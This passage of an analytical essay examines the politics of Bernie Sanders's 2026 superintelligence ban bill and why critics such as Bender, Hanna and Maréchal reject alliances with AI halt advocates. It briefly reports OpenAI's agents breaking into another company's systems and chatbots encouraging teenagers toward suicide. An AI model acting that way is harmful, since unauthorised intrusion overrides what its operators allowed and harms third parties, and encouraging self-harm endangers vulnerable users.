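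Critics could take this as an invitation, although Krueger did not address them by name and had just been writing about talks with China. But he mainly seems to want critics on the left to change their minds about AI, as Bengio did. A tactical alliance would require less of them, since Bender could help stop a data centre without agreeing that AI might kill everyone.

### Why Bender, Hanna and Maréchal refused

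With Nathalie Maréchal, Bender and Hanna (2026) went through clips of the panel in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast recorded on 4 May. Maréchal, the managing policy director of an internet institute at Northeastern University, has worked on technology policy in and around Washington for a dozen years. She had recently attended a press conference Sanders held with union leaders and thought it was excellent on how companies want to use AI against labour, but she was baffled to hear him talk about extinction.

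Maréchal thinks Sanders, and too many others in Washington, have fallen for the "enemy of my enemy is my friend fallacy". Sanders rightly dislikes what the technology companies are doing, she says, and the effective altruists are quarrelling with the companies' right-wing leaders, so he concludes that he and the effective altruists should be friends. She adds that effective altruists are spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, which gives people a motive to see them as friends. Bender advised following the money, which she thinks shows that neither side represents most people.

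It is true that two people with a common opponent may want incompatible things, and that one may later turn on the other. That is a reason to check what they want before working together, but it doesn't rule out a shared demand. Sanders and Yudkowsky have more in common than an opponent, since both support stopping the construction of data centres.

After a clip of Zeng hoping for a more compassionate world, Maréchal also conceded that people who listen to enough accelerationists can find it refreshing to hear from men with something that "kind of resembles a moral compass", in that they think mass death is worse than no mass death. Hanna replied, "What a low bar!" Maréchal agreed that the panel's ideas were still "cuckoo and bad". She had ranked halt advocates morally above accelerationists, which Torres had declined to do, but she didn't see this as a reason to work with either group.

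Maréchal was harsher about Krueger. She mentioned an essay by Torres on the varieties of pro-extinctionism, and said she got the vibe that Krueger was scared but also "giddy" about the possibility of human extinction. Bender agreed, noting that he had called the arrival of superintelligence the most significant event in history. But people say similar things about nuclear war without looking forward to it. Krueger had just predicted that superintelligence built with anything like today's technology would probably wipe us out, and he has founded an organisation to stop it.

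Hanna objected that Krueger's talk of autonomous systems takes responsibility away from the people who connect those systems to hospitals, government offices and other critical services. Bender granted that Krueger seemed to hold the companies accountable to some extent, and suspected this was how he had won over Sanders. The clip supports her point about accountability. Krueger told the panel that companies were designing AI to act alone and that this was their goal, but he said much less about the officials and managers who decide where to use it.

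Both Bender and Maréchal criticised Sanders's comparison with nuclear treaties. Maréchal pointed out that nuclear weapons exist and have been tested, and that nobody talks about a bomb as though it made decisions. Bender said that Cold War governments made promises about their own weapons, whereas an AI treaty would commit them to regulating private companies. That difference is real, but governments have made such commitments before. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, which private companies made.

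### What the September bill would ban

Sanders went further on September 3, when he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence. They introduced it on September 23, after Coxon's resignation had made extinction front-page news. The podcast and Marx's article came before the bill, so their objections concern Sanders's campaign rather than the bill's text.

The bill combines a permanent ban with a conditional halt. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would ban building or deploying a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second definition is very close to the one in MIRI's draft treaty. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the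 ceiling in MIRI's draft and the same as Stop AI's initial limit. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The United States would also have to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

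Despite its title, the bill would probably ban AGI too. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The version Stan describes requires a system to outperform people, but so does the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Either wording would therefore ban roughly what OpenAI says it exists to build. This is much closer to what Gebru and Torres want than a ban on a far more powerful machine would be.

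The summary's wording is also vague enough to cause disputes. A prosecutor could argue that the best models on sale already match people across a broad range of tasks, while a company could point to tasks they still do badly. Mitchell made a similar complaint about the threshold in FLI's 2023 letter. The limit of 10²⁵ operations is easier to apply, because inspectors can estimate how much computing a company used without agreeing on what intelligence is.

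Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe as saying that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present path and calls a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

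These statements would do little to reassure Torres. Cerón Uribe's remark contains both sides of the coin that Gebru and Torres describe, and Scholz qualified his support for a permanent ban with a phrase that suits a temporary one. Yet both men backed a text that sets no conditions under which superintelligence could be built later, so anyone who wanted it built would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

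### Supporting a demand while rejecting its premise

Many people at progressive organisations in Washington have told Maréchal that they should "make common cause" with the safety movement and teach it to care about racism and poverty, because the same policies would reduce both kinds of risk. She says this is impossible because the risk of extinction is made up, and a civil rights group would be lying if it claimed that a rule against discrimination would also prevent a robot uprising.

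People can form a tactical alliance without making arguments they believe are false, which she rightly says nobody should do. Marx supports a moratorium on data centres and says in the same article that Sanders is wrong about AI, and a civil rights group could do the same.

Scherer's objection is harder to avoid. He argues that politicians who accept that transformation is imminent limit the debate to the conclusions that follow from that premise, which favours the industry. Suppose an insurance company tells its claims staff that AI will soon do their jobs and offers them lower pay. If their union believes the forecast, it may bargain only over redundancy payments, whereas it can refuse the cut if it thinks the company is bluffing. Scherer says companies already use the threat of AI to make workers accept worse conditions, and that some which claimed to have replaced people later quietly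 rehired them.

He also thinks politicians are preparing for the wrong disaster. The eight most valuable American companies, all heavily invested in AI, make up nearly 40 per cent of the S&P 500's value. The largest technology firms planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, much of it borrowed. Many data-centre loans fall due within a few years, so AI could cause a crash just by making money more slowly than lenders expect. A halt to construction would limit this borrowing, but it might also cause the crash that Scherer wants to prevent.

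As Scherer says himself, this warning doesn't depend on how capable AI is. His case against the premise does depend on it, and much of that case is now out of date. He relies on a 2025 study in which AI made programmers 19 per cent slower, and dismisses AI agents as language models linked to other software that repeat and amplify their errors. Hanna likewise called it "bullshit" when Krueger said that leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code, but AI now writes most of it. Since the podcast, OpenAI's agents have also broken into another company's systems. Sanders cited that incident as a reason for his bill, so he no longer has to rely on forecasts alone to argue for a pause.

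Hanna had a better argument about evidence. She said that high scores on coding tests do not show how well a model will do real work, since companies may have trained it on the answers and the tests often do not resemble any actual job. The agents' break-ins also do not show that superintelligence is two or five years away. A critic can reasonably accept that AI has become dangerous and still reject Krueger's dates.

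A law against superintelligence is harder to support on those terms than a moratorium on buildings, because its name implies that superintelligence is possible. But a legislature can ban something that doesn't exist yet. Many countries have outlawed human cloning, which nobody is known to have done, and people who thought it was decades away could support those laws. A critic could likewise endorse the 10²⁵ limit as a restriction on AI companies that makes sense whatever they build.

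### Jobs, wealth and legislators' time

Hanna's other main objection is that halt advocates don't care about the concentration of power. She noted that Tegmark wanted "all the great upsides of AI" without the dystopia, and took this to mean that he would not object to the companies if they gave up superintelligence. She and Maréchal think the companies' power is the problem. Maréchal described the technology industry's takeover of the American government as the most important current issue, and blamed it for helping to put Donald Trump back in office.

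A halt would leave much of that power in place. If Congress stopped all training above 10²⁵ operations, the largest companies would keep their existing models, data centres and government contracts. They might also face less competition, because rivals could not overtake them by training a larger model. The charters could have a similar effect if only rich companies could afford to meet their conditions.

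This is a serious criticism of a campaign that asks for nothing else, but it doesn't apply to Sanders. In June he proposed a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Shapero reports in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that Sanders asked how anyone could "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan. He said AI had some positive uses and asked how it could improve human life instead of enriching Musk and other billionaires.

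The June proposal is somewhat at odds with the September bill. If companies paid the tax in shares, the public would own part of an industry whose most ambitious product Sanders wants to ban, and a strict ban could reduce the fund's value. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* that Altman approached Sanders privately to discuss public ownership. An executive who expects regulation may well prefer public ownership to a ban because it gives the government a stake in his success.

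Hanna also argues that legislators spend time on extinction that they could spend on other harms. Her example is SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models, which she says crowded out measures on discrimination, labour and copyright before the governor vetoed it. This could be true, but it would be hard to prove without knowing what the legislature would otherwise have passed.

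To rebut Sanders's claim that the Senate had never seriously discussed the threat, Bender recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer had held nine forums on AI and devoted one entirely to the threat. Sanders had overlooked that forum, but the other eight were about other subjects, so her example supports the opposite of her conclusion.

The September bill gives Hanna's view more support. The sponsors' summary lists a ban, a pause, an agency, penalties and international agreements, and none of them mentions jobs, discrimination or electricity. The March bill had covered all the issues together, so that Congress could not lift the moratorium by addressing only extinction. Sanders has kept working on the other issues, but with separate bills, his colleagues can support one and ignore the rest.

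### Elections and the Bannon question

At the April panel, Tegmark said he liked to joke about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition". Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, had signed FLI's statement against superintelligence in 2025, and in September Sanders attended an AI conference alongside him. Tegmark told the panel that 95 per cent of Americans opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. Hanna asked which poll he meant. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, since few people would tell a pollster that they favoured an uncontrolled race of any kind.

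Broad coalitions can win votes that narrow ones lose, and their members need to agree on what to do, but not on why. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative columnist who has spent years opposing Sanders shares his alarm about job losses and the power of Silicon Valley but rejects his policies. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a protest called Stop the AI Race, where several speakers talked about chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves, while most of the people the reporter spoke to feared that AI would take over and kill everyone. The two groups could march together because they wanted the same companies to stop.

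Bannon is a different kind of ally, because a coalition with him would include some of the people Maréchal most wants to defeat. She had just published an article urging people who work on technology policy to choose between fascism and democracy, and on the podcast she condemned the government's treatment of immigrants. Krueger wrote that he had not given up on Trump becoming worried about AI, because Trump could still stop the companies if he decided to. That hope makes sense to someone who puts preventing extinction above everything else, but a critic who joined such a coalition while thinking the risk of extinction is imaginary would be helping her opponents and getting little in return.

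Maréchal's complaint about election spending doesn't distinguish Anthropic from the halt advocates. A reader of Transformer who writes about left-wing politics and data centres said that Anthropic helped to defeat the progressive candidate Nida Allam, and that progressives who had liked another candidate, Alex Bores, liked him less after Anthropic began to fund him. Hashim also found safety advocates at odds with progressives in primaries in North Carolina and California. But Anthropic builds the technology that halt advocates want to ban, so its spending is poor evidence of what PauseAI or Krueger would do with political influence.

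Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir accused the traditional safety organisations of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people more committed to a pause. Gebru and Maréchal could agree with the accusation. But Shakir distinguishes people who would stop the companies from those who would not, which puts Yudkowsky on Shakir's side.

The same reader thinks safety advocates should make trades with the populist left to earn its trust. Sanders is well placed to help because people can see that he isn't promoting the industry when he talks about extinction, and because he campaigns on environmental issues that many in AI safety consider unimportant. For example, PauseAI might help a town's residents fight a data centre over their water supply, and the residents might later support a limit on training runs. PauseAI would have to loosen its narrow focus on catastrophic risk to do this.

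### Who would decide when the pause ends

Whoever ran the new department would largely control how the pause ended. The department would be cabinet-level, so the president would choose its head, subject to the Senate's approval. As Stan describes the bill, the rules would have to be clear but not necessarily strict. A president friendly to the industry could fill the posts quickly, issue short, generous rules, and start granting charters within months, while one who wanted the pause to last could leave posts empty. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, so the first possibility seems more likely under the present administration.

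FLI's statement requires both scientific consensus and public support, while Sanders's pause could end without either. His ban on superintelligence would remain in force, but the department would have to judge which systems the ban covered, and a company seeking a charter would argue that its new model fell outside it.

An advisory board of AI experts would guide the department. Its members might include people like Zeng, who hopes for a benevolent superintelligence, or Krueger, who expects one to destroy us, or a researcher on leave from OpenAI. Bender thinks several of the people who advise Sanders should not be called scientists, and she would presumably object to most of that list. If she and others who share her view stay out of the coalition, they will keep their independence and can go on saying that the premise is false. But they will have less influence over who sits on the board,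 and the halt advocates who helped Sanders make his case will have more.
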